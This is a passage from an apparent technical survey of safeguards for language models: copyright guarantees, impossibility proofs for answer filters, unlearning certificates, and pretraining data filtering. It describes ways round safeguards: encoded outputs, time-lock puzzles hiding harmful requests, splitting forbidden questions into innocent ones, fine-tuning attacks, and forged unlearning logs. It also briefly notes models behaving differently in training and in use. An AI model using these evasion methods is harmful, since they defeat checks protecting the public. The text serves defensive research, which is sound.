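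The main published objection is that the guarantee covers one prompt at a time. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that a model can be k-near access-free for an arbitrarily small k and still let a user reconstruct its whole training set through many queries, because each answer may leak up to k bits. For example, suppose a safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, and another model biases the coin slightly according to one bit of the training data. With k = 0.1, the favoured side can come up 53.6% of the time. A user could then identify the bit with roughly 99% confidence after about a thousand repetitions and move on to the next one.

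Cohen also shows that the two-halves construction can fail on a single prompt. He imagines a training method that builds a lookup table, so that a description of a book's ideas retrieves the book. The half-model trained on the book gives it a probability of 1. The other gives it a tiny probability, but the book is the only output that both consider possible, so taking minimums and rescaling raises its probability to 1. The theorem still holds, but k for that prompt is so large that the bound is useless. Nobody trains language models this way, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still protect well in many natural settings. But his examples show that meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that a model won't copy.

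Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue on legal grounds that both DP and near access-freeness are in some ways too strict, because copyright law allows, and even encourages, authors to borrow ideas and to quote or parody protected text. They argue that both are also too lenient in other ways, because a model that never saw a novel may have seen a long quotation from it in someone else's review.

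Cohen proposes a replacement that takes account of many prompts and of copies in other works. It compares what a user produces with the real model to what the same user would have produced if the developer had removed one work and everything derived from it. Suppose training is (ε, δ)-differentially private and each copyrighted work influences at most one item in the dataset. If the user's chance of copying in that hypothetical setting is at most β, the chance with the real model is at most

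(e^ε · N + 1)β + N·δ

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the dataset draws on. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ small enough to ignore, keeping the risk below 10% requires a β of about three in a billion. Cohen conjectures that a careful user could get β down to about one in a million or one in a billion, but nobody can check it. He also calls it hopeless to assemble a dataset this clean for pretraining, though he considers tens of thousands of items feasible, which might be enough for fine-tuning.

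### Judging an answer from the answer alone

A guarantee for hazardous knowledge might instead come from a filter that inspects the model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove that no such filter can be perfect if it sees only the answer. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The filter judges meaning. If a text is forbidden, then so is any reversible encoding of it that the recipient can decode.
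- The model can apply any encoding that the user specifies to its own output.
- The filter doesn't know which encodings the user knows.

Suppose the filter allows some texts and blocks others. For any allowed text, there is a code that turns some forbidden text into it. The user may have agreed on that code with the model, in which case the harmless-looking text carries the forbidden content and the filter should block it. A consistent filter therefore has to block everything or allow everything.

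By this standard, a filter could not clear even a shopping list, because the list could contain the laboratory technique under some code. A practical filter only needs to estimate whether a text is likely to contain the technique. The theorem therefore rules out certainty but not a filter that stops nearly every real attempt.

The user has to tell the model about the code, usually in the prompt, so a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together can look for such instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover these filters, or filters that examine the model's internal activity. They argue that checking prompts is difficult too, because no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do, but they acknowledge that this result doesn't strictly apply to computers with limited memory and inputs of limited length.

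The proof is also limited because its code fits one particular forbidden text, which a real attacker doesn't have yet. The attacker would need a general-purpose code, and its output would often look like gibberish. A filter could block gibberish, but this would hinder people who want encoded text for innocent reasons. The assumption about the model's abilities, however, has become easier to satisfy because tools that let models run programs are now common. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues noted that models often made mistakes in calculations and might need such a tool to apply an encoding reliably.

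Their other argument is that a user can get around a filter without using a code, by asking for harmless parts in separate conversations and putting them together. No single conversation contains the whole, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect it. This works only if the user knows which parts to request and how they fit together. A model that will supply any letter of the alphabet has not revealed a secret recipe by doing so, because the user would already have to know the recipe to ask for its letters in order.

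### Harmless answers that add up

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measure how much a collection of permitted answers helps with a forbidden question. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀)

An attacker whose chance of answering a four-choice question correctly rises from 25% to 85% has gained about 1.04. The factor p₁ keeps small probabilities from dominating. Going from 10% to 90% gives 1.98, while going from 0.1% to 0.9%, the same ninefold increase, gives only 0.02.

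Because a model's answers vary, the guarantee limits the *expected* impermissible information leakage. This is the leakage averaged over all the answers that the model and its safeguards might return, and summed over every forbidden answer. A safeguard is a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if this expected leakage is at most ε for any k questions and any attacker in a specified class. Here ε is an amount of information, not the ε of DP.

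If each of the model's replies leaks at most ε, then k replies leak at most kε, plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another beyond what the forbidden answer explains. This term is zero if, for example, the forbidden answer fully determines each reply. The result assumes that the safeguard ignores earlier conversations.

Glukhov and colleagues adapt a technique for asking sensitive survey questions into a mechanism that meets the definition. The user gets the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. The value of t is the permitted leakage per answer divided by the largest expected leakage any single answer could cause, or 1 if that ratio is larger than 1.

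Suppose the most revealing question leaks 0.2 on average, and the developer will accept a total of 0.2 over 20 answers, with no extra term for dependence. An attacker who starts at 25% would end at about 41% after a leakage of 0.2. Each answer is allowed to leak 0.01, so t = 0.01/0.2, or 5%. The model answers one question in 20 and returns a blank for the rest. If the same total has to cover 100 answers, the model answers one question in 100.

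If blanks are worthless to ordinary users, the model keeps exactly a fraction t of its usefulness wherever the developer applies the mechanism. The developer could apply it only to questions near the forbidden subject, but would then have to recognise them, and the attack works because its questions look innocent. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any mechanism of this kind, the more a legitimate question overlaps with a forbidden one, the less the model can help with it. For example, a vaccine researcher who needs most of the facts an attacker needs will lose most of the help that the attacker loses.

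The guarantee limits only average leakage, so some complete answers can still get through. In the example, an attacker who asks the most revealing question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one real answer. To provide the guarantee, the developer has to enforce the limit of k questions on people who can open several accounts. The developer also has to know the worst-case leakage over all questions and attackers, which nobody can calculate for a real language model.

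The attack is easier to test. Glukhov and colleagues took 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from the WMDP test that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. Small attacking models broke each question into six innocent-looking ones and put them to Llama 3.1 70B, a larger Meta model with filters on its inputs and outputs. For comparison, the same small models also wrote jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table gives the average leakage.

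| Attacking model | Subject | Innocent questions | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Innocent questions did better in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry wasn't statistically significant. They also set off the filters less often. With Mistral on biology, the filters flagged 0.34 exchanges per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. But the baseline was the small model working alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain a search engine could have provided.

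### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. They assume the filter uses much less computation than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as capable as the model would cost about as much to run, and the developer would also need a reason to trust it more than the model.

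The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that anyone can create the puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation. Solving the standard version requires repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

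Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The harmful request sits inside a puzzle that only the model has time to solve, and the puzzle sits inside text that looks just like an innocent prompt.

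Ball and colleagues prove only that their result holds for some language model. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and carries out the instructions inside, and they acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived. They defend the result by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real thefts. They also note that language models sometimes behave differently in training and in use. These points are a reason for caution with a model from an untrusted source, which someone might have altered to respond to hidden signals, but they are weak evidence about an ordinary model that nobody has trained to solve puzzles in its prompts.

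A companion theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, which *LLM Censorship* had left open. It holds even for filters with more computing power than the model, but it needs the stranger premise that the harm in an answer depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in it, and that neither the model nor the filter can evaluate that harm directly. This premise might fit a long business plan whose bad consequences appear only when someone carries it out, but not clear laboratory instructions, which an expert could recognise as dangerous by reading them.

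Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems support only the narrower claim that no external filter comes with a guarantee for every possible model. A developer who wants a guarantee has to know something about the model itself, such as how it was trained or what its training data leaves out.

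## Unlearning with a proof

If the owner of the phone number asks for its deletion, the developer can remove the page that lists it from the training data and train a new model, which is then certain not to have been trained on that page. Researchers call this retraining exact unlearning, and they use the same name for any procedure that gives the same result with less computation. Because training is random, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) requires that training on the page and then unlearning it produce exactly the same probability distribution of models as never training on it.

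By this standard, differential privacy (DP) isn't deletion unless ε = 0, and a model trained that way could learn nothing.

### Retraining part of a model

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning by limiting in advance how much of the model each page can affect. They call the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

1. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each page in only one of them.
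2. A separate model trains on each shard and exchanges nothing with the others.
3. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves its weights before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a query, the models vote.

When a deletion request arrives, the developer finds the one model trained on the page, restores the weights saved before the slice containing that page, and retrains from there without the page. With 20 shards and 50 slices, a single request could in the best case take 510 times less computation than full retraining.

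The savings shrink quickly with several requests, because the requests fall in different shards. Bourtoule and colleagues measured a 4.63-fold saving for eight requests on purchase records and a 2.45-fold saving for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, with accuracy falling by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the saving for 39 requests was only 1.36-fold and accuracy fell by 19 points, because models trained on small shards learn difficult tasks badly. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but this method can't delete those other images.

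A language model built this way would consist of, say, 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, and every answer would require all 20.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the proof also assumes people choose what to delete without looking at the released models. Someone who asks for deletion because the model output their phone number breaks that assumption. The paper restores a guarantee by drawing each shard independently, so a page can appear in several shards or in none.

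### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relax "identical" to "hard to tell apart". Let A be the training procedure, D the data, x the example to delete and M the removal procedure. M performs ε-certified removal if, for every D, every x and every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D without x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε

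A looser version adds a δ, as in DP. Most later papers call the same idea certified unlearning.

The same inequality defines DP, where it constrains the training procedure for every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, whether or not anyone requests a deletion. In certified removal, it constrains only what the developer releases after a request, which it compares with a model retrained without the deleted example. The guarantee therefore does not stop the model from outputting a phone number before its owner asks for removal. If the developer has already published the weights, the old copies still contain the number even after the request is met.

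A differentially private model satisfies the definition of certified removal even if the removal procedure does nothing. But a model can also satisfy it without being private. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and compares new ones with them, is not private at all, yet deleting an example from its list achieves certified removal with ε = 0.

Weights that are close to the retrained weights can still reveal that a removed record was in the training data. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a simple model has one weight that is exactly zero unless a certain record was in the training data. A removal procedure that shrinks this weight to 0.001 almost matches the retrained model, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the record was there. The developer therefore needs to add noise to hide the remaining error.

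Their algorithm works for linear models with a convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Deleting an example moves that point, and one step of Newton's method estimates where it goes:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the trained weights, Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. To mask the error in this estimate, the developer adds a random linear term to the loss during the original training. Each deletion uses part of an error budget, and the developer retrains when the budget runs out.

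On a scene-recognition task, a model that supported more than 10,000 deletions scored 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model, and each deletion required less than 1/250 as much computation as retraining. But the deletions applied only to the final linear layer. The large network that fed it was trained on public images, which Guo and colleagues assumed nobody would ask to delete.

### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

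Neural networks don't have convex losses, so there is no single lowest point to track as data is deleted. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) instead add noise until nobody can detect the effect of the deleted data.

1. Treat the trained weights as one long list of numbers and clip it to length C₀.
2. Take a step much like one in DP-SGD, but on the retained data only: clip the gradient to length C₁, add Gaussian noise to every weight and, if desired, shrink the weights slightly.
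3. Repeat step 2 until the proof's conditions hold, which took fewer than 100 steps in the experiments.
4. Fine-tune normally on the retained data to repair the damage. This can't weaken the guarantee, because it never uses the deleted data.

The first step puts the trained model and a hypothetical retrained one within 2C₀ of each other. The noise then hides more of the difference at every step, while clipping limits how far the gradients can drive the two models apart. Without the optional shrinking, T steps of size γ give (ε, δ)-unlearning when the noise has variance

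σ² = 9 log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss or how the original training worked, but it requires the retained data. It compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. It does not guarantee quality, so a procedure that replaced every model with random numbers would pass with ε = 0.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the deletion of a random 10% of the training data from two small networks, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. One network had about 4,000 weights and classified handwritten digits, and the other had about 20,000 weights and classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the noisy steps removed nearly all the model's accuracy, and the final fine-tuning then restored it faster than retraining could. The table gives the epochs (passes through the data) needed to reach each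 accuracy.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Retraining from scratch | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 |

They also tried a small three-layer network on top of a larger frozen one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, while retraining took 34. DP training never passed 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50, because it had to cover the whole deleted group in advance.

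The damage can persist in a larger network. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image model with millions of weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. The method adds noise to every weight, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. At the same σ, the noise would be about 220 times as long for a billion weights as for 20,000, while clipping would limit the useful part of each step to the same length.

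Dolgova and Stich also show that a proof of this kind can't guarantee both a good model and a real saving over retraining. The proof holds for any starting weights, including random ones. Suppose noisy fine-tuning of the trained model misses its accuracy target one time in 100. With ε = 1, the same steps from random weights can miss it at most about 2.7 times in 100, so they train a model from scratch equally fast. This casts doubt on the savings in the table. If the guarantee holds, most of the savings can't come from knowledge left in the trained weights, and retraining with the same steps should be nearly as quick.

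Their remedy is to add noise to one block of weights at a time and replace the worst-case distance 2C₀ with the distance that probably separates the original and retrained models. This avoided much of the collapse in tests on small image datasets. But measuring that distance properly would require retraining, so a developer has to estimate it, and the certificate depends on the estimate.

### Missing data and repeated requests

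A developer may no longer have the original training data, and someone who downloads an open-weight model usually never had it. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a surrogate dataset with similar statistics. The method calculates the gradient on the remaining data from the gradient on the deleted examples, since the two add up to zero in a fully trained model. It uses the surrogate data only to estimate the Hessian. The less the surrogate resembles the original data, the more noise the method adds.

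The method still needs the deleted examples, and its proof requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks with all their weights trained. It also requires the exact statistical distance between the two datasets. Someone without the original data can only estimate this distance, which Basaran and colleagues acknowledge weakens the guarantee.

Deletion requests also keep coming, so a developer may have to release a series of models. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, point out that a guarantee for each model doesn't automatically cover the whole series, because an observer can compare the releases. If the developer adds fresh noise to every release, supporting up to M deletions requires a variance on the order of M times that needed for a single release. Kuang and Xia instead keep the previous noise and add a small increment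 each time. Successive Newton estimates make similar errors, so the added noise has to hide only the change in the error, and the worst-case variance stays close to that of a single release. For 1,000 deletions this requires much less variance, but the theory covers models with a fixed number of weights and a linear predictor, such as one that estimates credit defaults.

*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the definition to models that learn new tasks between deletions. It finds that certified deletion then conflicts with maintaining performance on earlier tasks, which doesn't happen when the dataset is fixed.

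### Why the proofs have not reached large language models

Each method fails on large language models for a different reason. Newton's method needs a convex loss, and the Hessian of a billion-weight model would have 10¹⁸ entries. *SoK* (2026), a survey, concludes that methods based on convexity scale poorly to deep networks. Noisy fine-tuning doesn't need convexity but adds too much noise to large models. SISA avoids these mathematical problems, but the developer must plan for it before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can convert a finished model such as Llama 3 405B, and that these methods are very expensive at that scale.

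*From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It certifies deletion from a linear layer that reads the internal representations of a frozen three-billion-parameter model, and it deals mainly with rounding. Proofs assume exact arithmetic, but software rounds every number, and over many deletions the stored equations drift from the true ones. A model can then solve the stored equations and still be too far from the retrained model. The paper's software bounds that distance and releases the model only if the bound is small enough. The certificate covers only the records used to train the linear layer, so if the frozen model memorised the phone number in pretraining, the number is still there.

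### What a perfectly retrained model can still say

If these obstacles disappeared and a developer could delete any page from a large language model with ε = 0, the resulting model would behave like one trained without the page. As described earlier, such a model can still guess a phone number or derive a toxic molecule.

Bogen and colleagues give two more examples. In the first, a developer deletes everything about one person and retrains the model, but the data still describe many similar people. When a user enters the person's address and demographic details, the model combines them with what it learned from the others to infer the person's state of health, without drawing on any deleted record. In the second, the developers of the image model CommonCanvas trained it without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the training data included personal photographs in which he appears, and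 the model can still draw him.

Deleting more material is not a simple remedy. To keep Spiderman out of an image model, a developer could remove only the official artwork and miss the Halloween costumes, or remove everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue, and ruin the model for other purposes. The definitions of exact and certified unlearning do not help with this choice, because they take the list of deleted items as given. For the laboratory technique, choosing that list takes most of the effort. Even after the deletion, a user can still paste a published protocol into the prompt.

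In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler gap. They slightly altered deleted CIFAR-10 images and found that for over 7% of them, an unlearned model still recognised an altered version that a retrained model got wrong. They prove that some such disagreement can survive certification, but for a strict certificate (ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵), the probability in their theorem is only about three in 100,000. The finding is more worrying for methods without a proof.

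### Showing that a deletion happened

The owner of the phone number may reasonably ask for evidence. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the final weights can't provide it, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

Thudi and colleagues imagine a dishonest developer who must give an auditor a log of the training run, containing the saved weights and the batch of data used at each step. The auditor repeats each step and accepts the log if the results match within a small tolerance, which is needed because different hardware rounds differently. A training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch, so the developer can replace a batch containing the deleted record with one that lacks it but has almost the same average gradient. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they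 managed it for standard models and datasets. The forged log describes a plausible run that never used the record and ends at the original weights, so the developer can claim to have unlearned the record even though the model hasn't changed.

They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, not of the weights it produces. A developer can usefully prove only that it ran a particular algorithm, perhaps with cryptographic evidence of the computation. The definition of certified removal fits this view, since it compares probability distributions over models, and no one can tell from a single model which distribution it came from. Forging may also be harder for a memorised phone number than for a typical record, because few other pages would push the weights in the same direction. A test can still expose a failure if the model keeps reciting a number that should be in none of its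 remaining data.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a condition on the model's outputs that an auditor could test statistically. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) use a simpler check for language models. The developer computes how much less probable each deleted text is than it was under the original model, and checks whether this drop separates the deleted texts from the retained ones. They tested eleven unlearning methods that come without proofs, and none passed this check while also forgetting the material, keeping other knowledge and hiding from outsiders what had been deleted.

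Their solution first trains the model to increase the drop, so the developer optimises the same number it will present as evidence. The original model, from which nothing has been deleted, then drafts every answer, and a filter rejects drafts that are much less likely under the unlearned model. This improved the scores, but it is suppression, because the developer would still be running the model that memorised the phone number.

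## Filtering the training data

To delete a page exactly, a developer has to train a second model without it. A filter gives the same result with only one training run by removing the page beforehand. Suppose the filter checks each document separately and rejects the page with the phone number. The training data is then the same whether or not the page was in the original collection, so the page has ε = 0 without added noise.

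That assurance holds no matter how an attacker queries or fine-tunes the model, but it covers only the documents that the filter rejects. Nothing limits the influence of a document that the filter misses, and the model may still infer what the rejected documents contained from the remaining text.

For the phone number, these gaps are usually small, because a program can recognise the format of a phone number and delete every copy. The laboratory technique is harder to filter out. If 5,000 pages describe it and a filter catches 98% of them, 100 remain. Ramesh and colleagues' small model needed only 15 appearances to learn a fact without DP, so 100 pages might well be enough for a model to learn the technique, though only tests can show whether they are.

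### Finding the documents to remove

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter for text related to biological threats. The first stage uses little compute and runs on every document, and the second checks the flagged documents more thoroughly.

1. The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To compile it, they had Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, extract terms from 15,231 scientific papers on hazardous topics. They kept terms that appeared often enough in these papers relative to general biology papers. The program flags any document that contains at least two of the terms.
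2. The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that they fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that a flagged document belongs to the hazardous domain. They set the threshold at about 1%, so the filter discards many documents that are probably harmless.

The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a held-out set, but in a mixture that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. This is partly because its terms include "memory b cells", which are part of the immune system, and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA.

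The 15,231 papers come from the WMDP team's own collection, which includes the papers behind the test questions. The filter could therefore target the test much more precisely than a developer could target real hazardous knowledge, for which nobody has a list of source papers. The 98% figure also refers to papers from the same collection. Because dangerous information might appear elsewhere in other forms, O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added the rewrites to the classifier's training data.

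A classifier that does well in testing can still make a poor filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to harmful and harmless exam questions. Sonnet itself was the best classifier when given written rules. But when they added it as a second step after a smaller fine-tuned classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. They used the smaller classifier alone for their main result.

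Running a filter adds little to the computation for training, less than 1% for the two-stage version in *Deep Ignorance*. The greater difficulty is that the developer has to decide what to remove before pretraining begins. Rathi and Radford found that waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective.

Some companies already filter their training data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material before training its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about their filtering.

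### What filtered models still know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and more examples of following instructions. Their strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of the documents (about 35 million) in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the second. Their weak filter did the same in the first stage but added the classifier in the second, where it removed only 4.96%. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

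The table gives their scores in per cent. The two biology columns show scores on the harder versions of the WMDP test described earlier. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects. The last column shows the average score across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | WMDP biology, choices shown | WMDP biology, choices hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
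| Strong | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Weak | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |

The filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when the choices were hidden, but nine or ten points above that when the choices were shown. They may have kept some knowledge, or they may have learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests that work even on questions chosen to be hard to guess. Lack of practice with the format doesn't explain the low scores, because when O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 harmless multiple-choice questions, each gained only about two points.

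The most encouraging part of the result is that general ability hardly changed. But even the unfiltered model lacked expert knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 64.63% on the version with the choices shown. Filtering would have to keep more hazardous knowledge out of a stronger model, which may also be better at inferring what the filter removed.

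Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Filtering lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction. They count only the accuracy above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Subtracting the score expected from guessing is reasonable, since correct guesses aren't knowledge. But the filtered model still answered about 91% as many questions correctly as the unfiltered one, and it kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The percentage also looks large partly because the unfiltered model scored only slightly above guessing. With the answer choices shown, the same formula gives a reduction of 42% for the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* and 50% for the weak filter, although the two experiments used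 different selections of questions.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves unwanted phrases in the documents that remain. In the web text that Rathi and Radford used, their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents concerned medicine. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so many of the documents it didn't mark also contained medical text.

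They filtered individual tokens instead. This requires a label for every token, which no existing dataset provides. To make the labels, they ran sample documents through a Google model and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and the label spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" can be labelled, not just "catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the pretraining data. The classifier uses the text on each side of a token, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

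Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. The first, loss masking, leaves the medical tokens in the text but never trains the model to predict them. In the notation used earlier, the loss becomes

L(θ) = −Σᵢ mᵢ log f_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where mᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The second, token removal, also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never reads it.

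The difference matters for private data because loss masking still lets a phone number have some influence on the model. The model is never trained to produce the number, but the number stays in the input while the model's weights are adjusted to predict the words that follow. Token removal eliminates that influence, much as Zhao and colleagues' masks do for secrets that a screener finds.

Rathi and Radford's experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. To compare token and document filters, they trained 521-million-weight models with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

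### What a 7,000-fold compute slowdown means

The best-known figure from this work is a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 for token removal in the largest model, compared with about 30 for document filtering. It measures how far filtering sets a model back in predicting medical text:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot each one's loss on medical articles against the computation used to train it.
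2. Measure the filtered model's loss on the same articles.
3. Use the plot to find how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach that loss.
4. Divide the computation used for the filtered model by this amount.

Rathi and Radford trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so computation grows roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the 1.8-billion-weight model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights. A slowdown of 30 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million. The smallest unfiltered model in the comparison had 61 million weights, so the 7,000 figure is extrapolated and should be read as approximate.

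Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on English, biology and much else, so the slowdown doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computation to restore the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of fine-tuning separately.

Other tests confirmed that the models had lost real ability. They scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine didn't change. Claude Sonnet 4 judged free-form answers to common health questions and rated the token-filtered models at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered one. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, a model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Like the privately trained models in Ramesh and colleagues' study, it made up an answer when it lacked the knowledge.

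The slowdown grew with model size for both token and document filtering, which is a good sign for larger models. However, Rathi and Radford caution that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this removes more harmless text and weakens the model in other subjects.

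### Fine-tuning a filtered model

An attacker with the weights can try to teach the model what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this with the 10,000-step attack mentioned earlier, which made two passes through the WMDP authors' collection of papers on hazardous topics. An attacker could not easily find better text for this test, because the collection includes the papers behind the test's questions. Even so, the filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model.

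The comparison models were unfiltered and had undergone circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies the paper reviewed lasted 3,000 steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless text gave clearer evidence about what was left in the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Those articles couldn't have taught the models about biological threats, so circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge. The filtered models' scores didn't change, which suggests that filtering had largely removed it.

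The filtered models held up less well against an attack that directly alters a model's internal activity. The attack raised their scores when the answer choices were visible but not when they were hidden, which again suggests that test-taking tricks account for some of the multiple-choice results.

An attack of 305 million tokens is also small compared with pretraining, which used about 1,800 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text to train on.

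Rathi and Radford measured resistance differently. They fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model, and counted the tokens this took. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the forget domain towards random values. The table shows the results for models with 1.8 billion weights.

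| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering with loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering with removal | 13 |

The RMU model was initially far worse at medical text than any filtered model, but it recovered most of the lost performance within a few steps. A low score before an attack is therefore weak evidence of how long a safeguard will last.

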